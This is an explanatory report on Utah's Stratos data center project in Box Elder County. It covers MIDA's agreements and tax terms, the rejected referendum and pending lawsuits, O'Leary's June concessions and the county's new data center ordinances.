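The county has a strong but limited role in reviewing the plans. MIDA must create a seven-member Development Review Committee, chaired by Morris or his designee. The county recommends the other six members, and MIDA's board appoints them. The committee approves subdivision and site plans and makes recommendations on the master plan for each phase. MIDA expects a local landowner to take part.

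The county has limited control even though it holds six of the committee's seven seats. MIDA's board can remove members at will, and members may refuse an application only if it breaks MIDA's own standards. The board can also bypass the committee on a master plan by attaching the plan to a development agreement and approving both at a public meeting. The committee should help catch problems with roads, drainage or lighting, but it is poorly suited to stopping the project.

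The county also negotiated limits that apply for the interlocal agreement's 50-year term. The agreement prohibits new water wells in the project area and caps hotel rooms at 150. MIDA must report water and natural gas use to the county every quarter. Noise at the project area's boundary may not exceed 55 decibels by day or 45 at night. The noise limit protects ranches outside the project area, but the area is so large that the boundary could be miles from the engines.

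### The permits still to come

The two votes did not approve the full project, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The project still needed a water right, an air quality permit, approval of its drinking water system and permits for any discharge into surface water or groundwater. As of early May, the state's environmental regulators had received no permit applications, Utah Public Radio reported. Each draft environmental permit would go through a 30-day public comment period, with a hearing on request. After the county's vote, one commissioner also described it as the beginning of the process, according to East Idaho News' *Commissioners OK controversial data center proposal for Box Elder County*.

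These later decisions matter more than usual because MIDA leaves most of the regulation of power plants to other agencies. Once state and federal regulators have approved a plant, the developer can build it without another MIDA permit, as long as it is in the general area shown on the approved plans. MIDA can also approve a master plan before the developer owns the necessary water rights. Whether the campus can operate as planned therefore depends mainly on the air permit and the water right.

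### The energy tax

MIDA can charge a municipal energy tax of up to 6 percent. Morris proposed 0.5 percent for data centers to keep the project competitive with other states, and Stevenson supported him, according to the minutes. Most other energy users in the project area would pay 6 percent. The draft interlocal agreement lists the data center rate as ".05%", but the ordinance and the development agreement both list 0.5 percent.

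The tax applies to the "Delivered Value" of gas and electricity, which is their fair market value including transport and service charges. The ordinance exempts energy used mainly to produce more energy, so the gas the power plant burns should be exempt, while the electricity the data centers use is taxable. Energy a company produces for its own use is also taxable, because the ordinance covers use as well as sales. If one company owned both the plant and the data centers, it might have to argue with tax officials over a fair price.

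The table assumes a delivered price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and full output all year, so it overstates actual revenue. The tax would rise or fall in proportion to the price.

| Capacity | Electricity per year | Value at 6 cents | Tax at 0.5% | Tax at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 26.3 TWh | $1.58 billion | $7.9 million | $95 million |
| 7.5 GW | 65.7 TWh | $3.94 billion | $19.7 million | $237 million |
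| 9 GW | 78.8 TWh | $4.73 billion | $23.7 million | $284 million |

At 7.5 GW, the lower rate would save data center operators about $217 million a year. The county would lose that money only if they would have come at the 6 percent rate.

MIDA estimated that the county would receive about $30 million a year from the first phase and $108 million a year at full size. The table shows that a 0.5 percent energy tax could not raise this much by itself. The tax would raise $30 million from 3 GW only if electricity cost almost 23 cents per kilowatt-hour. MIDA's estimates also include several local sales taxes on the energy, and these would have to supply most of the money.

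The county has some protection if the estimate is wrong. MIDA agreed to adjust the energy tax so that the county receives at least $30 million a year from the first phase and $108 million a year from the full project. If electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy tax alone could cover those amounts at rates of about 1.9 and 2.3 percent, well below the 6 percent limit. The guarantee should therefore hold even if electricity is cheap, but it would be worth little if the campus used no energy.

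The $108 million minimum is also uncertain because the interlocal agreement ties it to a campus of about nine gigawatts, and the developer now plans 7.5. If revenue fell in proportion, the county would receive $90 million, and it is unclear whether MIDA would have to make up the difference.

At the developer's request, MIDA can also raise the tax that data center tenants pay on electricity to help fund power plant construction. The county's minimum payments come first.

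### Property tax rebates

The agreements confirm large property tax rebates. The power plant and data centers would make annual payments of 1.2 percent of their taxable value in place of ordinary property tax. MIDA would then return most of the money:

| Per $1 billion of taxable value | Land and buildings | Data center equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment at 1.2% | $12 million | $12 million |
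| Refunded to the taxpayer | $2.73 million | $12 million |
| Paid to the developer | $7.42 million | None |
| Kept by MIDA and the state | $1.85 million | None |

The refund on land and buildings lowers the charge to 0.927 percent, the total property tax rate in Box Elder County. MIDA pays the developer 80 percent of what remains. The developer must spend this money on uses allowed by the law governing MIDA, such as roads and other public infrastructure. A special district could also borrow against this income. The Governor's Office says the developer, "not county taxpayers", will pay for all public infrastructure. That is correct for existing taxpayers, but some of the developer's money would come from property taxes paid on the campus.

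The equipment refund could be the largest concession. A 3 GW first phase would contain roughly $105 billion of Nvidia products. At 1.2 percent, the payment on them would be $1.26 billion in the first year, and MIDA would refund all of it. The refund would shrink quickly as the chips lost value. Counting the whole amount as lost revenue would be wrong, because without a refund a tenant would probably choose another state.

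The county government and local schools have no guaranteed share of these payments. The county may pass some of its energy revenue to the Box Elder School District, but it does not have to.

The county would receive the $16.2 million it wanted for early expenses in three annual payments of $5.4 million. The first is due within 30 days of the first building permit, so the county would have to cover any earlier costs itself.

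### 2,000 jobs or 4,850

The Governor's Office says the developer has committed to a projected 2,000 permanent jobs for county residents when the campus reaches full size, along with thousands of construction jobs over ten years. The development and interlocal agreements that the board approved do not require any jobs, so the county could not easily enforce the 2,000-job projection.

The water application that O'Leary Digital's subsidiary filed in October lists 4,850 employees, more than twice the figure of 2,000 jobs for county residents. The larger figure may also include commuters, contractors and tenants' staff. A water applicant also has reason to plan for everyone who might use water, and a higher headcount supports a larger request. Until the developer explains the difference, it is safer to use 2,000 when judging the benefit to the county and 4,850 when planning for water and traffic.

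### The national security case

MIDA needed a military reason to take on the project. The Governor's Office says the undersecretary of the Air Force had asked MIDA to find locations for independent energy and computing power, because defense operations depend on both. Morris called the project "a national security imperative". At the April meeting, Sean Fulenbaugh, a National Guard general, spoke about energy resilience and AI. Michael Moore of Hill Air Force Base said the project could speed up the replacement of old buildings there.

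O'Leary and Adams put more weight on competition with China. O'Leary said in MIDA's press release, published by Utah Business, that China was adding power and data centers at an unprecedented pace. Adams told the board that "the country that controls AI will control the world." If they are right, more American computing capacity is valuable even if its first customers are commercial. But the same would be true of almost any large American data center, so it does not explain why this one needs a military authority.

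Critics object that MIDA is lending its powers to a commercial project. Utah Citizens' Counsel, a civic group, argues that MIDA's involvement turned the county from a regulator into a negotiating partner. The project's origins give the objection some support, since MIDA acknowledges in the development agreement that the developer brought it the project after signing up the landowners. The Air Force may well have wanted such a site, but MIDA did not find this one through a military search.

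The agreements also reserve no computing capacity or electricity for the armed forces. According to the area plan, hyperscalers' clients are expected to include the federal government and defense companies, but a tenant could comply with every term of the agreements without serving either. The Deer Valley hotel has a clearer military benefit, because service members can book 100 of its rooms at special rates. A power plant that serves only its own campus also would not supply Hill Air Force Base during a blackout.

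The plan's legal argument is careless in places. It cites President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 as part of "established federal policy" on secure computing, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, 15 months before the board adopted the plan.

The most definite benefit to the military is money. MIDA must give the state a portion of its share of the property tax payments and spend the rest on military purposes. For every $10 billion of taxable land and buildings, MIDA and the state would divide about $18.5 million a year. That could pay for real improvements at Hill, but it is an argument for taxing a commercial data center to fund defense, which is weaker than the claim that national security requires this particular campus.

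## The attempt to force a referendum and the lawsuits

Opponents of the May 4 votes asked for a countywide referendum, but Box Elder County refused to let them collect signatures. The opponents appealed to a state court on June 3. The same day, a nonprofit and five residents filed a broader suit against MIDA and the county. A separate group of opponents is suing O'Leary for defamation in federal court. All three cases were pending on October 1, and no news outlet appears to have reported a ruling in any of them by December 4.

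### How a county referendum works

Article VI, Section 1 of the Utah Constitution lets citizens put the legislative acts of local governments to a public vote, as Utah Citizens' Counsel explains. Voters can only uphold or repeal what officials have passed.

Sponsors first apply to the county clerk. Before they collect signatures, the county attorney reviews whether the law allows a vote on that kind of decision, and the county estimates what repeal would cost. In Box Elder County, sponsors would have needed signatures from 5,422 eligible voters for each resolution, according to KSL's *Box Elder County officials rebuff effort to force ballot questions*. That is about one in 12 of the county's 65,000 residents, including children. According to Hoodline's *Box Elder Showdown* (2026), an AI-assisted article, sponsors would have 45 days to collect the signatures if a judge allows the petitions.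 They would need about 120 valid signatures a day on each petition.

The county attorney's review depends on the difference between legislative and administrative acts. The county's statement defines legislative acts as those that "create new laws of general applicability based on weighing broad policy considerations" and administrative acts as those that "simply implement laws that already exist". A new zoning code is a clear example of a legislative act. Utah Citizens' Counsel gives a clear example of an administrative one, a staff member's approval of a utility hookup that complies with an existing contract. The distinction prevents opponents from forcing a vote on every permit and purchase, but many important decisions fall between the two categories.

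Box Elder County had an earlier dispute, over a landfill, about whether residents could vote on a commission decision. A group of northern Utah governments asked a judge whether the commissioners' approval of a sale was a legislative or an administrative decision, according to KSL's *Box Elder residents may not get to vote on landfill after all*. Stephen Hadfield, who was already the county attorney, said citizens could not vote on every decision the commission made.

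### The petitions and the county's refusal

Two groups filed three applications in early May. The main group was Box Elder Accountability Referendum (BEAR), run by local volunteers. County Clerk Marla Young forwarded the first application to Hadfield's office, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center opponents pursuing ballot initative to challenge plans*. KPCW's *Box Elder residents organize against Stratos data center* (2026) reports that opponents wanted two questions on the November ballot, one for each resolution. Brenna Williams, a BEAR organizer, told News From The States that if repeal could not get rid of Stratos, she hoped the county could at least renegotiate some of the tax terms.

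Hadfield rejected the applications on May 28. He said he was "legally bound" to do so and expected the sponsors to appeal. He reasoned that the consent resolution, which let MIDA include private land in the project area, implemented the state law that governs MIDA. He reasoned that the interlocal agreement implemented MIDA's plan and was "a specific contract between the County and MIDA", the Daily Herald reported.

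The county also estimated that repeal would cost it $5.4 million a year at first and $108 million a year in the long term. The first figure equals each of the three payments MIDA promised for the county's early expenses, and the second is the promised minimum for the full campus. The county would receive this money only if the project went ahead, so repeal would have reduced its expected revenue rather than its existing budget.

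### Were the resolutions legislative?

BEAR's appeal is before the 1st District Court in Brigham City. The county and O'Leary Digital, which are both defendants, argue as follows:

1. Only legislative acts can go to a referendum.
2. An act that carries out existing law is administrative.
3. State law already provided for county consent to a MIDA project area, so the consent resolution carried out existing law.
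4. The interlocal agreement carried out MIDA's plan and set terms between two governments, without making law for the public.
5. Neither resolution can therefore go to a referendum.

BEAR accepts that only legislative acts qualify for a referendum but argues that the resolutions were legislative. Farrah Pliley, a BEAR member, told KSL that this was "because they permanently affect governance, taxation, development and the future of Box Elder County". *Trying to get the Stratos data center on the ballot* (Knox, 2026) reports that BEAR's attorneys argue the resolutions carried the force of law and dealt with land development, property tax revenue and the environment.

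BEAR has a good case on the consent resolution. Counties also zone land under state law, so acting under a state law cannot by itself make a decision administrative. The MIDA law sets no test for when a county should consent. The commissioners had to weigh revenue against water, air quality and the future of the valley, which looks like a policy choice. Their decision also resembles a very large rezoning, because it changed the law that applies to about 40,000 acres. Utah Code's *Applicability of other law* exempts a project area from county ordinances.

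The county's best argument is that the commission wrote none of the new rules. The county says in its court filing that it "merely agreed to MIDA's and the private landowners' request". A judge could accept this and treat the commission's consent as one step in a state process that concerns particular pieces of land.

BEAR's case on the interlocal agreement is weaker, because contracts over services and revenue are ordinary county business. But the county's claim that the agreement implemented MIDA's "existing" plan is also flawed, because the plan could not take effect until the county consented at the same meeting. The agreement also limits wells, hotel rooms and noise for 50 years, which is closer to regulation than to an ordinary service contract.

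BEAR says a 2018 Utah Supreme Court decision supports its position, according to KSL's *Referendum on Box Elder County data facility won't be on November ballot* (2026). The decision is probably *Baker v. Carlson*, which concerned the redevelopment of a mall site in Holladay. The court allowed a referendum on the city's new master plan for the site but not on its agreement with the developer. If the judge follows that approach, voters might get to vote on the consent resolution but not on the interlocal agreement.

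BEAR also objects that Hadfield ruled on the petitions "as counsel loyal to his client, the commission". Hadfield does have a conflict of interest, because he advises the officials whose decision the petitions challenged. The conflict probably will not determine the outcome of the appeal, because the judge can answer the legal question without relying on his opinion.

### What "irrevocable" means

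Even if the consent resolution was legislative, BEAR faces another obstacle in the MIDA statute. The statute makes consent from the county and landowners "irrevocable" and allows MIDA to rely on it for "long-term planning, contractual commitments, and issuing bonds or other indebtedness", according to the January 2025 text on the legal reference site FindLaw. This rule reassures investors, who would hesitate to buy a bond that depends on decades of tax revenue if a later county commission could withdraw the land.

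KUER (2026) reported that Hadfield's office cited the rule when it rejected the petitions. Under the county's interpretation, the commissioners' consent was final once given, so a referendum could not reverse it.

BEAR relies on the constitution and Utah Supreme Court decisions, which Williams said entitle residents to settle the matter by referendum, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center foes sue to reverse decision*. If voters have a constitutional right to a referendum on the consent resolution, the Legislature cannot remove that right by calling the consent irrevocable. The statute's wording also allows a narrower argument. Revoking consent means withdrawing it after it has been given, but a referendum could be part of deciding whether the county gives consent at all. The statute's section on consent does not mention referendums.

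Banta (2026) reported in September, in *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*, that the possibility of a referendum depended on the words "irrevocable" and "administrative". "Administrative" matters more, because if the judge finds the resolutions administrative, BEAR loses whatever "irrevocable" means. If the consent resolution was legislative, the county would have to show that one word in a statute can defeat a constitutional right, which seems harder to argue. Utah Citizens' Counsel expected a fight over whether state law overrides such a vote and called the question "uncharted legal territory".

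### Referendum cases that became moot

Sponsors can also lose because the vote would no longer change anything. In *Haney v. Tooele County*, residents petitioned for a referendum on a 2020 rezoning of 22 acres, and the clerk rejected the petition for too few signatures. While they were suing, the land became part of the new city of Erda. The Utah Supreme Court held that the referendum was moot because the county no longer had authority over the land, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *New Case Summary*.

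The defendants could point out that Box Elder County has also lost its land-use authority in the project area. The comparison is limited because Erda's incorporation was separate from the rezoning, whereas Box Elder County lost its authority through the same consent that BEAR wants to overturn, so repeal could restore it.

The Legislature can also make a referendum pointless. Residents challenged the county clerk's decision to invalidate about half the signatures on their petition against a development agreement for Dakota Pacific Real Estate's project at Kimball Junction. In August 2025, a judge found the petition irrelevant because a new state law allowed the project anyway, KPCW (2025) reported. Lawmakers could pass a similar law for Stratos, although they may be reluctant after voters removed Senate President Stuart Adams in the June primary.

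### The motions to dismiss

O'Leary Digital asked the court to dismiss BEAR's appeal on July 30, and the county did the same a day later, according to KSL NewsRadio's *O’Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court to dismiss data center foes’* (2026). In a motion to dismiss, a defendant argues that a case fails legally even if the plaintiffs' facts are right. O'Leary Digital wrote that the commission "merely implemented existing law", and the county argued that "neither of the resolutions at issue here is legislative".

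The two sides mostly agree on what happened, so a ruling on the motions could settle the main question. If the judge denied the motions because the resolutions were legislative, BEAR would have won most of its case in that court.

A change of judges had already delayed the appeal. Judge Maynard withdrew, and Judge Walsh of neighboring Cache County took over, according to Box Elder Accountability Referendum (2026) in its newsletter, *From the Bear Den*. By June 29 the group thought a vote in 2026 was unlikely, and the November election passed without one.

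### The suit by Alliance for a Better Utah

Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive nonprofit, and five anonymous Box Elder County residents sued in the 3rd District Court in Salt Lake City. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that they named MIDA, the county commission, Adams and State Senator Jerry Stevenson as defendants. The plaintiffs want the court to nullify the approvals by MIDA and the county, which would halt the project, whereas BEAR wants a public vote.

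The plaintiffs' broadest claim is that MIDA's whole legal framework is unconstitutional because it cuts off citizens' legislative rights, according to *Nonprofit’s lawsuit challenges not only Stratos Project, but MIDA’s code* (Cabrera, 2026). *Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA* (Alliance for Better Utah, 2026) describes MIDA as an unelected body with permanent control over taxation, health and land use. The plaintiffs also say the lack of a public vote or input violated residents' civil rights, according to *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights* (Martin, 2026). MIDA can answer that the elected Legislature created it and that the county's elected commissioners had to consent. But that consent is permanent, so voters cannot change the arrangement by electing different commissioners.

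A ruling that accepted this claim might also cast doubt on MIDA's earlier project areas, including the one at Hill Air Force Base. Courts often avoid such broad consequences when they can decide a case on narrower grounds, and the plaintiffs offer several.

One claim is that Senators Adams and Stevenson could not lawfully sit on MIDA's board while serving in the Legislature, because the constitution bars a person from holding two offices of public trust at once. The plaintiffs argue that this voids the approval. But the other four sitting members also voted yes, and four is a majority of the board's seven voting seats, so a judge could disqualify the two senators and still uphold the vote.

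The plaintiffs also accuse Adams of breaching his duty to MIDA by accepting $135,000 for his political action committee from MIDA contractors. They say the money arrived days after the county's vote, so it could have influenced the approvals only if someone had promised it earlier. According to KSL's *Second lawsuit takes aim at Box Elder County data center project*, the suit includes a demand to "disgorge these funds", which probably refers to this donation. If so, the plaintiffs could win on this point without affecting the project.

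A simpler claim is that MIDA's board had too little evidence of landowner consent on April 24. According to MIDA's minutes, Paul Morris, then its director, told the board that all the private landowners had signed. If he has the signed forms, the claim will probably fail. If an owner had not signed, MIDA had no power to include that owner's land.

The Alliance also cites an op-ed in which the commissioners wrote that a no vote "would not have stopped the project". It treats this as evidence that they had no real choice, although they were legally free to refuse. The argument is awkward for BEAR, which needs the vote to be a policy decision. The vote is harder to describe that way if the commissioners had no real choice.

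The county had not responded to this suit by August 5, according to KSL NewsRadio. On October 1, O'Leary Digital's chief executive declined to comment on any of the three cases, KSL reported.

### The defamation suit

Several opponents of the project are suing O'Leary and the Fox News Network for defamation over O'Leary's claim that opponents had links to China. KSL NewsRadio described the case in August alongside the suits by BEAR and the Alliance, so it is almost certainly the third lawsuit KSL counted in October. The plaintiffs could win damages, but a ruling would not affect the project's approvals.

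### What the rulings could change

| Ruling | What would follow |
|---|---|
| The judge rejects BEAR's appeal entirely | The approvals stand, unless a higher court reverses the ruling |
| Both resolutions can go to voters | BEAR may collect signatures for a vote on each |
| Only the consent resolution can | Voters may get to reject the project area itself |
| Only the interlocal agreement can | Voters may get to cancel the county's terms, but the project area remains |
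| The Alliance voids the approvals | MIDA and the developer need new approvals or a new state law |

A win for BEAR in the 1st District Court would not stop the project by itself. The group would still have to collect the signatures and win the election, and probably defend the result against further lawsuits.

If voters repealed only the interlocal agreement and left the consent in place, the county could lose its ban on new wells, its noise limits and its guaranteed revenue, but MIDA would keep control of the land. BEAR would then have to hope that MIDA and the developer wanted a new agreement enough to offer better terms.

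Losing the consent would hurt the developer more now than it would have in May. Two of the three commissioners who approved the project, Lee Perry and Boyd Bingham, lost their primaries, so a new request after January would go to a changed commission. KSL reported that the county zoned previously unzoned land on the same day it banned large data centers. Stratos is exempt from both measures, but would probably lose that exemption if it were no longer in a MIDA project area. The commissioners' argument that a no vote would not have stopped the project was plausible for unzoned land in May, but would be much weaker today.

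In the meantime, O'Leary Digital can continue with engineering and permit applications. Borrowing for construction would be harder because a court or the voters might cancel the project area, along with its tax rebates and 30 years of protected development rights.

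## The concessions of June 2026 and the new county rules

Opponents got faster results from politicians than from the courts. Within a month of the county's May 4 vote, Governor Spencer Cox issued an order on large data centers and O'Leary agreed to give up about half of the project area. By the end of June, Senate President Stuart Adams and two of the three county commissioners had lost their primaries. The county has since banned large data centers, but the ban does not cover Stratos, and O'Leary's concessions do not appear to be in any contract.

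### Who opposed the project

The opposition crossed the usual political lines. New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah* describes ranchers and retired dairy farmers working alongside environmentalists from Salt Lake City. A longtime member of a far-right militia attended a Memorial Day weekend rally at the State Capitol. Brenna Williams, the BEAR organizer, is a Republican and a retired econometrician who objected mainly to the tax terms. About 200 BEAR members divided up the research on water rights and referendum law, and one of them, Jayden Weekes, explained the findings in short videos filmed in her living room. Social media personalities urged their followers to pay the $15 fee to protest the project's first water application, and thousands did.

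Ben Abbott, an environmental scientist at Brigham Young University who campaigns to save the Great Salt Lake, had told people not to worry much about data centers. The 35 already in Utah use a fraction of a percent of the state's water. He opposed this campus because of its size. In May, while state leaders were asking residents to water their lawns less, a report circulated that the campus could use up to 50,000 acre-feet of water a year, 50 times what the developer now wants. Karen Marriott, who in April had helped secure a $10 million donation for the lake from her family's foundation, told the magazine she felt "completely betrayed".

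Opponents also worried about heat. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, calculated that the campus would release as much heat each day as 23 nuclear bombs. If the bombs are the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, that is roughly 17 GW of continuous heat, which is about right for a nine-gigawatt campus when waste heat from the power plant is included. But a bomb releases its energy almost instantly, so the comparison is little help in estimating how much warmer the valley would get.

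Distrust of officials strengthened the opposition. Activists at Elevate Utah searched property records and found that House Speaker Mike Schultz had recently bought thousands of acres near the site. The purchase angered people who had paid little attention until then, though it does not show that Schultz influenced the approvals. He later publicly supported the referendum.

Some neighbors disagreed with the protesters. Tim Douglas, whose family has about 5,000 acres of farm and ranchland in nearby Howell, worried that stopping the project would encourage other residents to dictate what he could do with his own land. His relative Shane Holmgren is the largest private landowner selling to the project, with about 16,000 acres. Douglas said the water there was so salty that the land could support only one cow per 150 acres, compared with one per 20 on his own range. But another rancher, Odell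 Rinderknecht, feared that pumping would dry up the spring his valley depends on.

None of this shows what share of residents opposed the project. Carlisle's *In new interview, O’Leary talks that poll and paying for Box Elder* (2026) covers O'Leary's June 10 interview with FOX 13, in which he discussed a poll. The poll's sample and wording are unclear, so the primary election two weeks later is better evidence of local opinion.

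### The claim that protesters were paid

After the county's vote, O'Leary wrote on social media that more than 90 percent of the protesters were paid and bused in, some from outside Utah. He offered no evidence, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that reporting by The Salt Lake Tribune disputed the claim. On Fox News, O'Leary also accused local activists of being paid agents of the Chinese Communist Party. When New Lines Magazine asked Williams whether anyone had paid her, she answered that "the only paid foreigner in this whole deal is Kevin O'Leary," who is Canadian.

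Some protesters did come from outside the county. Douglas, who was at the May 4 meeting, complained about people who had driven up from Salt Lake City, but traveling to a protest is not evidence of being paid. Even at the lowest crowd estimate, about 600, O'Leary's figure would mean that someone hired at least 540 people for a county meeting in Tremonton without leaving any public trace. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the June primary, when the county's Republican voters removed two of the commissioners who had approved the project.

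### Governor Cox's order

Cox had at first defended the speed of the approvals. "I'm so tired of our country taking years to get stuff done," he told a reporter on April 30, four days before the county voted. At an energy conference in May, he said nine gigawatts of gas power at the site was "never going to happen", although the agreements MIDA's board had approved in April provided for a campus of that size. He later admitted that the handling of the project was "not good".

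On May 29, Cox issued an executive order with statewide guidelines for large data centers. Deseret News attributed the order partly to public scrutiny of Stratos. The order told state agencies to prioritize protecting environmental resources, according to KSL's *Utah Senate president calls for drastic reduction to Box Elder County data*.

The order may lead state agencies to examine the project's air permit and water right applications more closely, but they still have to decide under existing law. Cox cannot rewrite MIDA's contracts by executive order. He has more direct influence over MIDA through the board members he appoints.

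### Adams's demands and O'Leary's answer

Adams went further in a public letter to O'Leary on June 1. He faced two Republican challengers in a primary three weeks later. He also chaired the MIDA board and had voted with it in April to approve the full 40,000 acres. KSL reported that one of his challengers called the new position "too little, too late".

O'Leary resisted at first, telling The Salt Lake Tribune that the land cut was like selling someone a house and letting them live in "the upstairs toilet". He said many of the other demands were typical attempts to deflect political heat, and that his company would have agreed to them during the state's review anyway, according to KVNU's *Celebrity investor Kevin O’Leary responds to outrageous demands by Utah Senate president*.

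Three days later O'Leary gave in. The table compares the demands in the letter from Adams (2026) with the answers made public on June 4. The answer on land comes from O'Leary's own letter, which the Standard-Examiner quoted at length. The others come from Adams's account in the Utah Senate's *O’Leary Concedes to President Adams’ Demands* (2026).

| Adams's demand | Answer made public on June 4 |
|---|---|
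| Cut the project area by at least 75%, to about 10,000 acres | Remove 20,050 acres and keep most of the rest as open space |
| Use the latest water-saving technology and only as much water as is reasonably necessary | Accepted, without details |
| Treat any excess water and dedicate it to the Great Salt Lake at the developer's expense | Accepted, with no volume given |
| Sign a memorandum with the Utah Department of Natural Resources to conserve land inside the reduced area | Thousands of acres set aside for open space, wildlife and farming |
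| Use heat-capture technology and provide independent scientific and engineering analyses | Accepted |
| Help state agencies create a public website with all information on future approvals | Accepted |
| Use the best available technology and meet or exceed all environmental requirements | Accepted, without details |

Several of these conditions would be hard to enforce even in a contract. The developer already has to meet environmental requirements, and "industry-leading" stewardship, which Adams also demanded, has no agreed measure. The water condition, which Adams called a new commitment to the Great Salt Lake, covers only excess water, so if the campus used its whole supply, the developer would not have to provide any to the lake. The independent analyses and the website are more useful because anyone could check whether they exist. They would also address a common complaint in May, that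 O'Leary Digital had published no impact studies.

### How much smaller the project became

O'Leary agreed to remove 19,430 acres around Locomotive Springs and a 620-acre parcel near the highway. This would cut the 40,692 private acres in MIDA's April plan by 49 percent, to 20,642. Adams had demanded a 75 percent cut in the project area, which would have removed about 30,500 acres. *O'Leary Agrees to Cut Stratos Data Center Area in Half* (Salt Lake Magazine, 2026) and *Kevin O'Leary says he'll shrink the Box Elder data center* (Harris, 2026) both reported the cut as about 20,000 acres.

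Adams nevertheless announced that the project's "overall effective size" had fallen by 75 percent. To reach that figure, he had to count undeveloped land within the project area as part of the reduction. O'Leary promised to preserve "a majority" of the remaining 20,642 acres as open space, which would leave at most about 10,300 acres for construction, close to what Adams wanted.

This calculation's starting point is a problem because the data center itself was to occupy only about 10,000 acres under the spring plan. The Utah Governor's Office had told residents in its *FAQ on Stratos Project* that most of the 40,000 acres would remain undeveloped, and O'Leary had said on Fox News a few days before the deal that he might build on only 10,000. Williams called the negotiation "performance art", and she had a point about the data center, which may not have shrunk at all.

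O'Leary also wrote in his letter that a "broader expansion area" would remain available for advanced manufacturing and defense industries over 30 years. It is unclear how this fits with the promise of open space, since factories could later be built on that land. He added that any future changes would go through the same regulatory process as the project.

The Locomotive Springs cut is more substantial. The land lies just north of a state waterfowl management area whose springs, as O'Leary acknowledged, have declined significantly in recent decades. Keeping industrial buildings away from the refuge would protect it from noise, lights and traffic, but the effect on the springs will depend on how much water the campus uses.

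The same day, O'Leary Digital released maps showing a campus with half the original acreage and 17 percent less power, according to *New 'Wonder Valley' data center diagrams reveal 17% power reduction* (Roth, 2026). The power cut matches a drop from 9 GW to 7.5 GW, the capacity O'Leary Digital had announced in February.

### Whether the concessions bind the developer

Adams knew a letter would not be enough, so on June 1 he asked O'Leary to put the conditions into the "final agreements prior to their execution". This wording suggests that the parties had not yet signed all of the agreements. After O'Leary accepted, Adams said there "must be written commitments in place".

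No formal amendment to the project area or the agreements appears to have followed by early December, so the boundary approved in April probably still applies. In July, MIDA's spokesperson said the agency's work was paused because it had nothing to act on.

O'Leary's letter is best understood as a political promise. The Utah Senate could not sue under the development agreement or the interlocal agreement because it is not a party to either. Once in effect, the development agreement would still let O'Leary's company build under the April rules. If the company later wanted to use the land near Locomotive Springs, opponents could point to the letter but would struggle to enforce it in court.

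Making the promises binding would take several steps. MIDA's board could shrink the project area and write the heat-capture and study requirements into the development agreement. The Department of Natural Resources could sign the conservation memorandum, but such memorandums are often unenforceable, and a permanent restriction on the land title would be stronger. The water promises could become conditions of a water right. Adams was unusually well placed to advance the first step because he chaired MIDA's board.

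O'Leary still has practical reasons to keep his word. His company needs permits from state agencies, and breaking a promise that Utah's leaders announced publicly would make its next request harder to get approved. That pressure will weaken once the permits are issued and construction is under way.

### "We really screwed it up"

Soon after agreeing to Adams's conditions, O'Leary gave an interview to the Utah television station ABC4. East Idaho News republished it on June 6 as *Kevin O’Leary admits he ‘screwed up’ initial rollout of Box Elder County* (2026). O'Leary said he and Adams had "really screwed this up initially" and had made assumptions that were "just not right". He had expected residents to be excited about a $15 billion investment. He also said he should have addressed environmental concerns from the beginning.

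O'Leary did not apologize or concede that the critics were right about the project. In his letter to Adams, he had blamed much of the alarm on incorrect assumptions about land, water, heat, air quality and the schedule. He told ABC4 that he would take over the project's communications and that the plans and permitting would be transparent. His taking over might help clear up misunderstandings, but it was risky because his own claims about paid protesters and China had caused some of the anger.

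### The June primary

Perry, Bingham and Adams all lost in the Republican primary on June 23. Adams trailed one challenger by more than eight percentage points on election night, according to the Daily Herald's *Unpacking Utah's primary upsets* (2026). He then conceded to Stephanie Hollist, according to her Facebook post cited in the Standard-Examiner's *Election results* (2026).

KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* attributed all three defeats partly to Stratos. The link is clearest for the two commissioners, who had voted for the project and faced voters in the county where it would be built. Adams represented a district around Layton, next to Hill Air Force Base and well away from Hansel Valley. His loss suggests the backlash had spread, but is harder to attribute to one issue. The Standard-Examiner reported that two other incumbents, Weber County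 Commissioner Sharon Bolos and Trevor Lee, also conceded that night, so some voters may simply have wanted new people in office.

Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, thought data centers could become more politically sensitive after Adams's primary loss (Ballard, 2026, *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*). In April, voters in Festus, Missouri, had already replaced every incumbent up for reelection after the council approved a $6 billion data center. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026).

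### The moratorium and the December ordinances

On June 10, two weeks before the primary, the county commissioners unanimously approved a 180-day moratorium on new data centers. It did not apply to Stratos, KSL reported in *Box Elder County Commissioners approve data-center moratorium; Stratos project exempt*. The commissioners took public comments after the vote, and many residents said the moratorium did nothing about the project that worried them.

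The moratorium gave the county's planners time to write permanent rules. It was due to expire around December 7, and the commissioners passed two ordinances on December 2. The first bans large data centers in unincorporated areas (land outside cities and towns). Data centers are allowed there only if they require less than 10 megawatts of generating capacity and use less than 10 acre-feet of water a year. They must also be in a suitable zone, follow new guidelines and go through county review.

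| | County limit | Stratos as planned | Stratos compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 10 MW | 7,500 MW | 750 times |
| Water per year | 10 acre-feet | About 1,000 acre-feet | 100 times |

The power limit is the stricter of the two. A 10 MW data center that used water at the rate planned for Stratos would need only about 1.3 acre-feet a year. The county still allows small, conventional data centers but has effectively ruled out the kind AI developers want to build.

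The second ordinance zones the previously unzoned land, mostly for agriculture. Perry told KSL that developers would now have to go to the planning commission first and "won't be able to just circumvent the system". He said he would have preferred such a law years ago. Perry, who leaves office in January, said the ordinances would benefit future commissioners.

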